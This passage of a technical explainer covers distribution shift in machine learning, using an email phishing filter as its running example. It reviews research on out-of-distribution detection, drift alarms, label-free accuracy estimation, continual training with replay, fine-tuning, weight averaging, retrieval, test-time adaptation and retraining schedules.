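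Researchers also distinguish near-OOD tests, in which the new classes resemble the known ones, from far-OOD tests, in which they don't. For a classifier of animals and vehicles in small photographs, other everyday objects are near-OOD and handwritten digits are far-OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compares about 40 methods on such tests. The table shows AUROC for the four scores above.

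| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |

No method was best on every test. Nearest-neighbour distance did best of these four on CIFAR-10 but worse than plain softmax on near-OOD images for ImageNet. The gap between near-OOD and far-OOD results on ImageNet exists partly because Zhang and colleagues sorted those test sets into near and far by how hard they were for detectors.

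### Counting shifted variants as familiar

In these tests, the familiar images come from the same source as the training data and the new ones often come from elsewhere, so a detector can do well by picking up the change of source. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) demonstrated this on a benchmark built around handwritten digits, where a score based on low-level image statistics was nearly perfect even though it was designed to detect covariate shift rather than new classes.

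Full-spectrum detection counts shifted variants of the known classes as familiar, so a detector should accept a blurred or painted dog and flag only new classes. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted images, artistic renditions and the re-collected photographs of ImageNet-V2 to the familiar images, the softmax score's AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on near-OOD images and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far-OOD images. Most methods lost more than 10 points on the near-OOD tests. A method that groups the classes into a two-level hierarchy lost the least, falling from 72.9% to 66.2%. The best combination of training and scoring reached 69.7%.

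To isolate the cause, Yang and colleagues collected 31,807 images of 637 new classes from the larger archive that ImageNet came from. These images differ from ImageNet in subject but hardly in style. They then measured how well nine detectors separated the new images from three sets of familiar classes, averaging the results over 13 networks.

| Score | Familiar classes in ordinary photographs | In renditions | In sketches |
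|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 79.8% | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| Energy | 79.9% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8% | 37.8% | 30.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | 59.3% | 36.9% | 26.3% |

All nine detectors scored below 50% on renditions and sketches, so they usually rated a sketch of a known class as more suspicious than a photograph of an unknown one. A phishing filter with the same fault would flag the QR-code parcel scam before the calendar scheme. The newer detectors also lost nearly all of their advantage over softmax. The best of them led by 5.5 points on an earlier test set from a different source, but none led by as much as a point on the new images.

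Some of this sensitivity does not depend on what a network has learned. When Yang and colleagues ran detectors on networks with random parameters, which have no familiar classes, the detectors tended to flag blurred images and pass noisy ones, but they separated the images of new classes no better than chance.

Flagging a shifted variant can still be useful if the classifier would have got it wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' full-spectrum test, the classifier labelled only 54% of the familiar images correctly, compared with 76% when the shifted ones were left out. When the aim is to catch the classifier's mistakes, whatever their cause, the softmax score's AUROC on the mixture of sketches and new classes rises from 46.4% to 76.8%, the highest of the nine. A low softmax score is therefore fair evidence that the classifier may be wrong, but poor evidence that the input is a new kind.

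These results date from 2022 and 2023. Larger pretrained networks did better in some of the same tests. A classifier built on DINOv2, a network trained on unlabeled images, beat an ordinary classifier on every OOD test Zhang and colleagues ran, including the full-spectrum ones. CLIP clearly beat the ordinary classifier only on far-OOD images. The training data for both networks may have included many of the "new" classes.

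### Matching the score to the network

More recently, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 scores in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. They tested the scores on convolutional networks trained from scratch and on fine-tuned vision transformers, which process an image as a series of patches. They then used statistical tests to find the group of scores whose performance did not differ significantly from the best.

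Scores based on probabilities were best at catching errors on familiar images, with both convolutional networks and transformers. On the convolutional networks, energy and the highest logit most consistently did best for new classes close to the known ones. As the new classes became more distant, scores based on the geometry of the features did best, such as the distance to the boundary between two classes. On the transformers, the best scores mostly measured how much of an input's feature vector lies outside the main directions in which the training data vary.

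Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate these differences to neural collapse, in which a well-trained network's features tend to cluster tightly around their class averages and its final-layer weights tend to align with those averages. The convolutional networks had collapsed much further than the transformers. The connection is plausible for scores that measure distance to a class, because they are more informative when classes are compact.

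A developer can measure collapse on the training data alone. The researchers fitted a model that used eight such measurements to predict which scores would be competitive, then applied it to a type of convolutional network left out of the fitting. Choosing the best score on the predicted shortlist came 55% to 80% closer to the best possible choice than always using the strongest single score. This comparison favours the shortlist, because in practice someone would still have to pick the best of its eight or so scores. Random shortlists of the same length did worse on this type of network, but did about as well as the predicted ones on ImageNet models and transformers. So far, the method has worked only between closely related networks. The study's familiar images were also unshifted, so its rankings may not hold when the filter has to accept new variants.

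### Why most flags are not new kinds

Even a detector that catches nearly every new kind of input can produce mostly unhelpful flags, because new kinds are rare. Suppose a day's mail contains 950 familiar messages, 40 new variants and 10 messages of a new kind.

| Type of message | Number | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 950 | 5% | 47.5 |
| New variant | 40 | 60% | 24 |
| New kind | 10 | 90% | 9 |
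| Total | 1,000 | | 80.5 |

Only 9 of the 80.5 flags, about 11%, are for new kinds of message. Familiar mail accounts for 59% of the flags even though the detector rarely flags it, and variants account for 30%. If the test had not included shifted variants, new kinds would have made up 16% of the flags.

Reducing only one type of false alarm helps only moderately. New kinds of messages would make up 21% of the flags if the detector flagged 1% of familiar messages instead of 5%, and 15% if it flagged 5% of the variants instead of 60%. With both improvements, they would make up 44%.

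### Detecting change in a stream

The flags are more informative in total than individually. If all 1,000 messages were familiar, the detector would flag about 50, and chance would rarely move that number by more than 14. A count of 80 is over four standard deviations above 50, so the mail has almost certainly changed, although any given flagged message is probably not of a new kind.

Change detection looks for such shifts in a stream of inputs. One classic method, the cumulative sum, adds up small excesses over time:

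S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the day's measurement, such as the percentage of messages flagged, and k is slightly above the normal value of x_t. The system raises an alarm when S_t reaches a limit. Suppose the normal rate is 5%, k is 6 and the limit is 10. If the rate rises to 8% and stays there, the sum grows by 2 a day and the alarm comes on the fifth day. A single day at 9% adds only 3, which disappears after three normal days. A lower limit would catch changes sooner but cause more false alarms.

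Another approach is to compare a recent batch of inputs with an older one, for instance by training a classifier to tell them apart, as is done to estimate the divergence bound. A developer who always compares this month's inputs with last month's can miss slow drift, because each monthly change may be too small to notice. Comparing this month's inputs with the original training data would show the total change.

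Neither method shows whether the change affects the filter's accuracy. The December rush of parcels, for example, can set off the alarm even though the filter works as well as before. A developer therefore also wants to know whether accuracy has fallen, preferably without having to label the new mail.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

One simple method estimates accuracy on new messages from the filter's confidence. Suppose the filter is right on 950 of 1,000 labelled old messages. The developer finds the confidence level that exactly 950 of the 1,000 exceed, then counts how many new messages exceed it. If 820 of 1,000 do, the estimated accuracy is 82%. Other methods use the agreement between models, or check whether a model's answer stays the same when the input is slightly altered.

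*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it measured how closely a method's ranking of the models matched their ranking by true accuracy, on a scale from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). The table shows three of the better methods. Label matching compares a model's predictions on the new data with the label frequencies in the old data.

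| Test | What changed | Confidence threshold | Agreement | Label matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-V2 | New collection of photographs | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| iWildCam | Cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 |
| Waterbirds | Only waterbirds on land | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.88 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Only women who are ill | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 |

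The methods worked well on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies had mostly used, but much less reliably on many natural shifts. They did worst on subpopulation shifts, where Yu and colleagues suggest that shortcuts make models overconfident. For example, a network that has learned to associate blond hair with women classifies a blond man as not blond with high confidence, so its confidence doesn't help detect the error.

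The strongly negative values for label matching probably also arise because each of these subpopulation tests contains a single class. In the test of waterbirds on land, for example, a better model labels more of the images as waterbirds. This moves its predictions further from the old mix of waterbirds and landbirds, so the method estimates a lower accuracy.

A good ranking also doesn't guarantee a good estimate. A method could rank 30 filters perfectly and still overestimate each one's accuracy by 20 points. That would help a developer choose among filters, but not decide whether the one in use is still good enough.

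### Why concept shift leaves no trace in the inputs

Detection scores, change alarms and these accuracy estimates are all computed from inputs and a model's responses to them. If the inputs have the same distribution as before, so does anything computed from them. When the old courier scam text becomes a genuine bill, the filter is wrong about nearly every such message, but its confidence, how often it flags messages and its agreement with other filters stay the same.

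Detecting a concept shift requires information about the correct answers, such as complaints from customers whose bills never arrived or a fresh sample of labelled mail. The shift often comes with a visible change, such as a new web address behind the link. A change detector may then raise an alarm, but it can't show that the meaning of the notices has changed.

### Finding a new kind when the known classes also shift

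A developer with a batch of unlabelled new mail can adapt the detector to whatever has appeared in it, rather than only score messages one at a time. This is called open-set adaptation, and it becomes much harder if the known classes have shifted at the same time. Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025) prove in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* that an assumption that makes the task solvable under label shift is not enough under more general shifts. For any method, there are cases in which its expected error rate is at least 50%, even though a perfect classifier exists.

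They therefore also require that some available classifier can separate the new kind perfectly from the known classes, and that every known-class input in the new data could have occurred in the old data. Existing variants of the known classes may become more or less common, but no new variants may appear.

A standard method is to train a classifier to tell old mail from new and treat the messages it assigns to the new mail as new kinds. Suppose a known variant grows from 5% of the old mail to 30% of the new, while a new kind makes up 7% of the new mail. The variant is now a good sign that a message is recent, so the classifier flags the variant as a new kind too.

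Chaudhari and colleagues' method, CoLOR, instead looks for a classifier that flags a certain share of the new mail while flagging as little of the old mail as possible. If the share is 7%, a classifier can reach it by flagging the new kind of mail, without flagging any old mail. Reaching it by flagging the variant would also flag about 1.2% of the old mail, because the variant occurred there too. The true share is unknown, so CoLOR tries several values and keeps the classifier that flags the most new mail while flagging less than 1% of held-out old mail.

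The clearest results come from photographs of places, with indoor scenes as the known classes and outdoor scenes as the new ones. The researchers created the shift by changing the mix of indoor scenes. The table gives AUROC and AUPRC, and the latter averages the share of flags that are correct over different thresholds. Guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0.07, because about 7% of the shifted data are outdoor scenes.

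| Method | AUROC, no shift | AUROC, shift | AUPRC, no shift | AUPRC, shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARPL (does not use the new data) | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Classifier of old against new | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| CoLOR | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The shift made little difference to CoLOR but nearly halved the AUPRC of the standard classifier, although that classifier's AUROC was still fairly high at 0.91. The other methods also got worse as the new kind became rarer. On two other datasets, CoLOR's advantage was small. Its AUPRC was 0.33 against 0.24 for the next best method on small photographs, and 0.54 against 0.51 on product reviews, and results varied widely between runs. Outdoor scenes are also fairly easy to tell from indoor ones, which helps meet the condition that the new kind must be separable.

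Requiring known variants to occur in the old data is a serious limitation for a phishing filter. If the old mail contained no QR-code scams, flagging them would cause no false alarms on that mail, so CoLOR would probably classify them as a new kind, like the calendar-app scheme.

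## Updating a system so that it recognises new variants

Once people have labelled a few QR-code scams, the developer has to get the filter to recognise them without making it worse at what it already does well. She can change the filter's weights, give it new reference material, or let it adapt to the mail it receives. These methods differ in the resources they need, how much they can harm the filter's existing abilities, and which types of shift they can correct for.

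### Retraining, forgetting and replay

The most thorough update is to train a new model from scratch on the old and new examples together. The model keeps its old abilities because the old examples are still in the training set, but the developer has to repeat the full training run for each update and correct the old labels after a concept shift. If last year's courier notices are still labelled as phishing, for example, the new filter is trained on conflicting labels for the same text.

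Continued training is cheaper because it starts from the existing weights and uses mainly new data. Its weakness is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities during training on something new. The same weights serve many variants, so a change that helps with QR codes can also alter the score of an old tax scam, and nothing in the new data corrects the error. Developers therefore mix in old examples, which is called replay:

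total loss = loss on new data + λ × loss on old data

where λ sets how strongly training protects the old abilities.

Training on examples of old tasks can prevent a model from forgetting them, even if the original data was not kept. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a very small language model on four tasks in turn, such as adding numbers and sorting digits. Its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed each time it learned a new one. When the researchers had the model generate examples of its earlier tasks and trained it on those too, the forgetting disappeared. A phishing filter that generated its own training examples in this way would also reproduce its outdated verdicts.

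Replay works less well when a model has little spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained one small model on 17,000 tokens per parameter, mostly English, and then taught it Spanish. It could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, even when training penalised forgetting. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter could learn Spanish without getting worse at English. Most of these experiments used models far smaller than those in commercial use.

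### Eleven years of web text, one month at a time

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of continued training over time. They divided Common Crawl web text into 114 monthly portions, from May 2013 to July 2024, and gave them to a model one at a time. A model with 3 billion parameters first trained on 110 billion tokens from the first month. It then trained on a fixed number of tokens for each later month, about 2.9 billion in the longer runs.

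In month t, a share α of the budget B goes to new text, and each earlier month gets

(1 − α)·B / (t − 1)

If α, the share of tokens that are new, is 1/2, then half the tokens in month 101 are new and each of the 100 earlier months supplies 0.5%. If α = 1/t, where t is the month number, every month supplies the same share, so about 1% of the tokens are new.

The table shows how much each method's loss exceeded that of a model trained from scratch on all the months, so lower values are better.

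| Method | Text from earlier months | Text from the current month | Text from later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Replay, α = 1/2 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Replay, α = 1/t | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| Replay, α = 1/2, with a falling learning rate | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Retraining from scratch about every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

Training only on new data gave the best results on current text and the worst on old text. Using old data for half of the training mix prevented most of the forgetting, with slightly worse results on current text. When the learning rate was also lowered from month to month, this approach did about as well as periodic retraining on old text and better on current text, using 2.6 times less computing power.

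That saving depends on how often the developer would otherwise retrain. The continual run used 440 billion tokens, while training seven separate models used 1.16 trillion in total. But the last of the seven used only 220 billion, so a developer who needed just one up-to-date model in July 2024 would have used half as many tokens by training it from scratch.

The best amount of replay also depended on the subject. Half replay lowered the excess loss from 0.030 to −0.008 on current questions about mathematics, and from 0.070 to 0.038 on the manual for NumPy, an old programming library. It raised the excess loss from 0.045 to 0.065 on questions from the programming site StackOverflow, and from −0.002 to 0.032 on the manual for PyTorch, a newer library. Li and colleagues explain that much of the replayed text dated from before PyTorch existed. No method beat retraining on every test.

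### What a model loses for each fact it gains

More recently, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting answer by answer in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*. They continued training six open models on web pages collected after each model's knowledge cutoff, then asked the models questions drawn from daily news. Five of the six improved on events after the cutoff, with an average F1 gain of 0.043 across all six. Five also improved on earlier events, with an average gain of 0.027, and the models' average scores on 13 general tests hardly changed.

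These averages conceal many losses. One of the models, OLMo2-7B, gained 26.0% of the true-or-false questions about earlier events and lost 9.3% that it had previously answered correctly. Across 191 measurements with different models and settings, the relation was roughly

share lost = 0.60 × share gained + 0.025

A model that gains 20% of the answers would therefore lose about 14.5%, for a net improvement of 5.5 points.

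The researchers added no separate replay data, but the new pages contained plenty of old material. Only 30% to 40% of the web addresses were new to the archive. This overlap is realistic for web text, but a developer who trains a filter only on this month's scams can't count on the same protection against forgetting older ones.

Part of the improvement may also have little to do with new facts. Five of the six models improved by an average of 0.028 on news published after the last training data. They may have learned background that helps with later events, or become better at this kind of question.

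Öncel and colleagues found that training on a small, carefully filtered collection of 6 billion tokens worked nearly as well as training on a broader one of 40 billion. Performance also levelled off within the first third of training, so they recommend short runs at regular intervals.

### Choosing what to replay

A fixed replay share spends as much effort on abilities that are safe as on those that are fading. *TiC-LM* suggested adjusting the share as training goes on, and Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, developed a method that does so. It gives every candidate example a score:

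score of a new example = current loss − loss of a model specialised in the new data

score of an old example = current loss − loss of the original model

Suppose the current model has a loss of 2.4 on a new legal text and the specialised model has a loss of 2.0, so the text scores 0.4. The current model's loss on an old mathematics text has risen from 1.3 to 1.9, so that text scores 0.6. Its loss on an old news story has stayed at 2.1, so the story scores zero. Training uses the mathematics text first and skips the news story.

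When a 12-billion-parameter model learned legal text, this method reduced forgetting by 43% compared with a fixed replay share of 10%, with about the same performance on the legal text. It needs an existing specialised model and extra computing to score the candidates. Thede and colleagues tested it on legal and German text, where the old knowledge was still correct. With a concept shift, the update may need to raise the loss on old examples, and the method would then work against it.

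*When to Review* (2026) applies spaced repetition, a technique from human learning, by scheduling reviews of each example according to how well the model retains it. Even a little replay helps, according to *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026).

The order of the data may matter as well. In *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model received extra training on dated records about people, with each person's recent records in chronological order. Its accuracy on undated questions about current facts rose from 42% to 98%. Extra training could explain much of that gain, but it doesn't explain why a model trained on the same records in random order later needed 1.8 times as many steps to overwrite an outdated fact.

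### How fine-tuning distorts useful features

Developers often have only a few dozen examples of the new variant and want to fine-tune an existing model on them. Fine-tuning risks changing features that already worked for other variants. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) uses a simple two-layer model to explain how this happens.

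Suppose a filter computes

score = v·(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

where x₁ indicates a demand for money through a link and x₂ a demand through a QR code. Earlier training has set b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the feature treats both alike. The developer adds a new last layer with v = 0. The right score for either kind of demand is 2, but all her labelled examples use links.

If she trains only the last layer, v rises to 2 and both scores are right. If she trains every layer, v and b₁ grow together until their product is 2, with v at about 1.25 and b₁ at about 1.60. But b₂ stays at 1 because no training example contains a QR code, so the score for a QR code is only about 1.25 instead of 2. The filter fits its training examples perfectly but has become worse at recognising QR codes.

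Kumar and colleagues compared the two approaches on ten shifted datasets. Full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy on familiar data and 59% on shifted data, while training only the last layer gave 83% and 66%. They proposed training the last layer first and then the whole network. In the example, v would already be 2 when full training began, so no error would be left to distort the features. This two-step method beat full fine-tuning by about 1 point on familiar data and 10 on shifted data.

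Kumar and colleagues found that full fine-tuning could do better than leaving the features unchanged when the pretrained features were weaker or the shift was small. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025), full fine-tuning did better throughout the tests on shifted images, with 73% against 61% for training only the last layer. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) reports that full fine-tuning on limited data often reduces performance, even with the two-step method of training the last layer first.

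### Averaging old and new weights

Another remedy is to fine-tune as usual and then go part of the way back. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, called their version WiSE-FT. It averages each weight of the original model θ₀ with the corresponding weight of the fine-tuned model θ₁:

θ = (1 − α)·θ₀ + α·θ₁

Experiments with CLIP show the benefit of averaging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. Training a new last layer on ImageNet raised CLIP's accuracy there from 76.2% to 85.4%, but lowered its average on five shifted versions from 73.3% to 71.8%. Averaging the original weights with those of a fully fine-tuned model improved accuracy under these shifts by 4 to 6 points over earlier methods, and also raised ImageNet accuracy. On six other shifted datasets, an equal average (α = 0.5) was 1.7 to 23.2 points more accurate than ordinary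 fine-tuning, and lowered accuracy on the original data by at most 0.3 points. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when there is no other information to guide the choice.

Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models works because the fine-tuned model started from the original, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between their weights. Averaging two unrelated networks usually produces one that performs badly.

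Averaging the old and updated weights preserves old knowledge whether or not it is still correct. If only the last layer has changed, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the scores. Suppose the old filter gives the courier's genuine bill a phishing score of 3 and the updated filter gives it −1. With α = 0.5 the score is 1, so the averaged filter blocks the bill.

Newer methods are still often compared with WiSE-FT. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) and *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) both test a new method against it. The latter also includes the two-step method in its comparison and reports that longer fine-tuning still harms several recent alternatives. Some successors vary the mixture. *TRACER* (2026) describes one that chooses α separately for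 each input, and *ORBIT* (2026) averages during training whenever the model has moved too far from the original.

Averaging weights has had mixed results with language models. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), it made at least one of several attempts at a mathematics problem more likely to be right and gave later reinforcement learning a better start. But *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) merged a general model with its programming version and found no reduction in forgetting. The paper suggests that the two models' weights had drifted too far apart, which fits the requirement for a good path between them. *Model Merging* (2026) describes the practice as common but less systematically studied than other uses of merging.

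### Retrieving recent documents

A filter built on a language model can also get new information without changes to its weights. In retrieval, an encoder turns each document in a collection into a vector and stores the vectors in an index. When a message arrives, the system encodes it in the same way, finds the nearest documents and adds their text to the prompt. If the courier has published a notice about its new fees, the filter can use that notice the same day. Supplying the right version of the statute helped with the German law questions in the same way.

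The model still depends on the search, which can be out of date. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia, 2026) describes several ways this happens. An encoder trained before 2020 places "corona" near the wrong documents. One trained on text from 2018 associates "current US president" with whoever held the office then, so it tends to find old articles even when the index contains new ones. Some systems also search summaries of groups of documents, which can send the search to the wrong documents if nobody rewrites the summaries when the documents change.

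Updating the encoder creates a different problem, because its new vectors no longer match those in the index. Encoding billions of documents again is expensive. Shah and colleagues describe a method called query drift compensation, which estimates how the encoder's vectors have moved and shifts new queries back towards the old index. In its simplest form this amounts to

corrected query = new query vector − average movement

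which works only as far as different topics have moved in roughly the same direction. Encoders also forget during continued training, and in the work Shah and colleagues review, replay protected them better than penalties on changing important weights.

Some retrieval systems include dates in the vectors because an old case may depend on an old law. But retrieval doesn't fully solve the problem of ageing. Öncel and colleagues cite a study of daily news questions in which models' accuracy kept declining over time even with retrieval.

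### Putting examples in the prompt

The developer can instead add a description of the new scam, or a few labelled examples, to every prompt. This takes effect immediately, and she can undo it by deleting the text. But the model has to be able to use the examples. The regression transformers trained on few tasks, for instance, treated a new task as one of the old ones.

The examples also have to show the new situation. Nguyen and colleagues found that examples of the old rule can make predictions worse under strong concept shift.

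A statement in the prompt may correct only part of what the model has learned. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) finds that language models have at least two notions of the current year, one reflected in the year they state and another in how they divide years into past and future. The paper notes that this could complicate updating.

### Adapting without labels

Test-time adaptation changes the model while it is in use, with only the incoming messages to learn from. A well-known method is entropy minimisation, which Dequan Wang and colleagues introduced for this purpose in 2021 under the name Tent. Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is:

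H = −Σ_k p_k·log p_k

Tent makes small changes to the network's normalisation layers, which rescale its internal signals, to lower the entropy of its predictions on the current inputs. Entropy measures uncertainty, so a prediction split 60% to 40% has an entropy of 0.67, while one split 90% to 10% has 0.33. If blur or a new camera has shifted the internal signals, the changes can bring the signals for images of the same class back together. The method relies on the model's uncertain predictions being mostly right, because it strengthens whichever answer already has the highest probability.

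On a skewed stream, this can destroy the model. Suppose ten messages arrive. Nine are honest, with a score of −1, and one is phishing, with a score of 0.5. Positive scores mean phishing, and adaptation may only add the same amount to every score. Each message pushes the common amount in the direction of its own verdict with a force of

z·p·(1 − p)

where z is its score and p the corresponding probability of phishing. The honest messages push down with a total force of 1.77, and the phishing message pushes up with 0.12. With a step size of 1 on the average force, the phishing message drops below zero after three steps. From then on all ten messages push the same way, and the filter becomes ever more certain that everything is honest.

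Shuaicheng Niu and colleagues reported this kind of collapse in 2023, when they tested adaptation on streams with uneven classes, very small batches or several shifts mixed together. Their remedy was to skip unreliable examples and look for weights that could change slightly with little effect. A phishing filter would be especially vulnerable to collapse, since legitimate mail greatly outnumbers phishing.

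Newer methods adapt image models in other ways, but strong shifts still reduce their accuracy. *From Inference to Adaptation* (2026) compares four of them on corrupted ImageNet photographs. As the corruption increased from the mildest level to the strongest, the best method's accuracy fell from 54.3% to 33.4%, and the weakest method's fell from 49.2% to 26.2%.

### Training on a puzzle's own demonstrations

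Test-time training can do much more when the new input comes with correct examples. The solved pairs of grids in an ARC puzzle can form a small training set. In 2024 Ekin Akyürek and colleagues held out each pair in turn as a practice question and used the others as its examples. They added rotated and reflected versions of these questions, trained a small set of extra weights on the full set, and then had the model solve the test grid. They started again from the original model for each new puzzle.

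Test-time training, which updates a model's weights using the few examples supplied with each puzzle, raised accuracy to as much as six times that of models given only ordinary fine-tuning. With this method, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 53% on the public validation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Later reasoning models have far exceeded that score, but the gain shows that a model can learn much more from a handful of examples when its weights can change.

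The demonstrations contain the answers, so this method is closer to fine-tuning on a few labelled examples than to entropy minimisation. The system discards the changes after each puzzle, so they can't cause lasting forgetting. The same method could help with a phishing variant if people had labelled several examples of it, although rotating a grid has no obvious equivalent for an email.

### Which update repairs which shift

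| Method | What it needs | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining or continued training | New examples with correct answers | Any type of shift, once outdated examples are corrected or gone |
| Fine-tuning with averaged weights | A few labelled examples | Mainly covariate shift, since old answers keep some influence |
| Retrieval | A current document and an encoder that finds it | New facts and rules, including concept shift |
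| Examples or a description in the prompt | A model that can apply them | Covariate and concept shift within its existing abilities |
| Correcting the class frequencies | Unlabelled inputs and known error rates | Label shift |
| Entropy minimisation | Unlabelled inputs, without too much skew | Mild covariate shift |

Label shift is the easiest kind of shift to repair without new labels. Suppose tests have shown that the filter catches 90% of phishing and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate mail. If phishing makes up a share q of this month's mail, the filter should flag 0.90q + 0.01(1 − q) of all messages. If it flags 9.9%, then q is 10%, and the developer can adjust the filter's odds to match. This works only if the scams haven't changed, because a new variant would alter the 90%.

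A concept shift may leave the inputs unchanged, so the methods in the table that rely on unlabelled inputs cannot correct for it. Entropy minimisation would make the filter assign an even higher probability of being scams to the courier's genuine bills. The filter needs information about the correct classification, which could come from a label, a complaint or an announcement from the courier.

Until the first example or description of a new variant such as the QR-code scam arrives, none of these updates contains anything about it, and the filter catches it only if it already generalises to it. A description may come sooner than examples, for instance when another company warns of a new scheme. A language model that can apply the warning then has an advantage over a classifier that has to wait for labelled mail.

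### When to retrain

Updating too often wastes money and updating too rarely leaves the filter out of date. If accuracy falls steadily by d points a month after each update, the average loss over an interval of T months is d·T/2 points. Let an update cost C, and let each point of lost accuracy cost c per month. The cost per month is then

C/T + c·d·T/2

and it is lowest at

T = √(2C / (c·d))

Suppose an update costs £8,000, accuracy falls by one point a month, and each lost point costs £1,000 a month. The best interval between updates is four months, at an average cost of £4,000 a month, compared with about £6,700 for a yearly update. If continued training reduces the cost of an update to £2,000, the best interval is two months. Cheaper updates are therefore mainly a reason to update more often, which agrees with Öncel and colleagues' advice to plan short, regular runs.

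Real drift is less steady, so the developer needs a way to tell when to update the filter ahead of schedule. An alarm on the inputs can detect that the mail has changed, but it may also go off when the change doesn't affect the filter's performance, as with the December rush of parcel notifications. A monthly sample of labelled mail measures any drop in performance directly. Random sampling is inefficient, because if 1% of the mail is phishing, 1,000 messages contain only about ten scams. The developer can instead label more of the messages that the filter flagged or was unsure about, along with some that it passed confidently, and weight the results by how common each group is in the full mail stream.

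An announced concept shift calls for a faster response. If the courier introduces its fees on Monday, the filter starts blocking genuine bills that day, and waiting for the next scheduled update adds more errors. The developer can add the new rule to the prompt or the document collection immediately, then correct the old labels before the next training run.

Before she replaces the old filter, she should compare the two versions on each variant. At the rates Öncel and colleagues measured, an update that improves the average can still introduce errors in many cases the old filter got right. If those cases include a common scam, she can add examples of it to the replay data and train again. Training a small set of added weights, as Öncel and colleagues also did, makes mistakes easier to undo because the original weights don't change.
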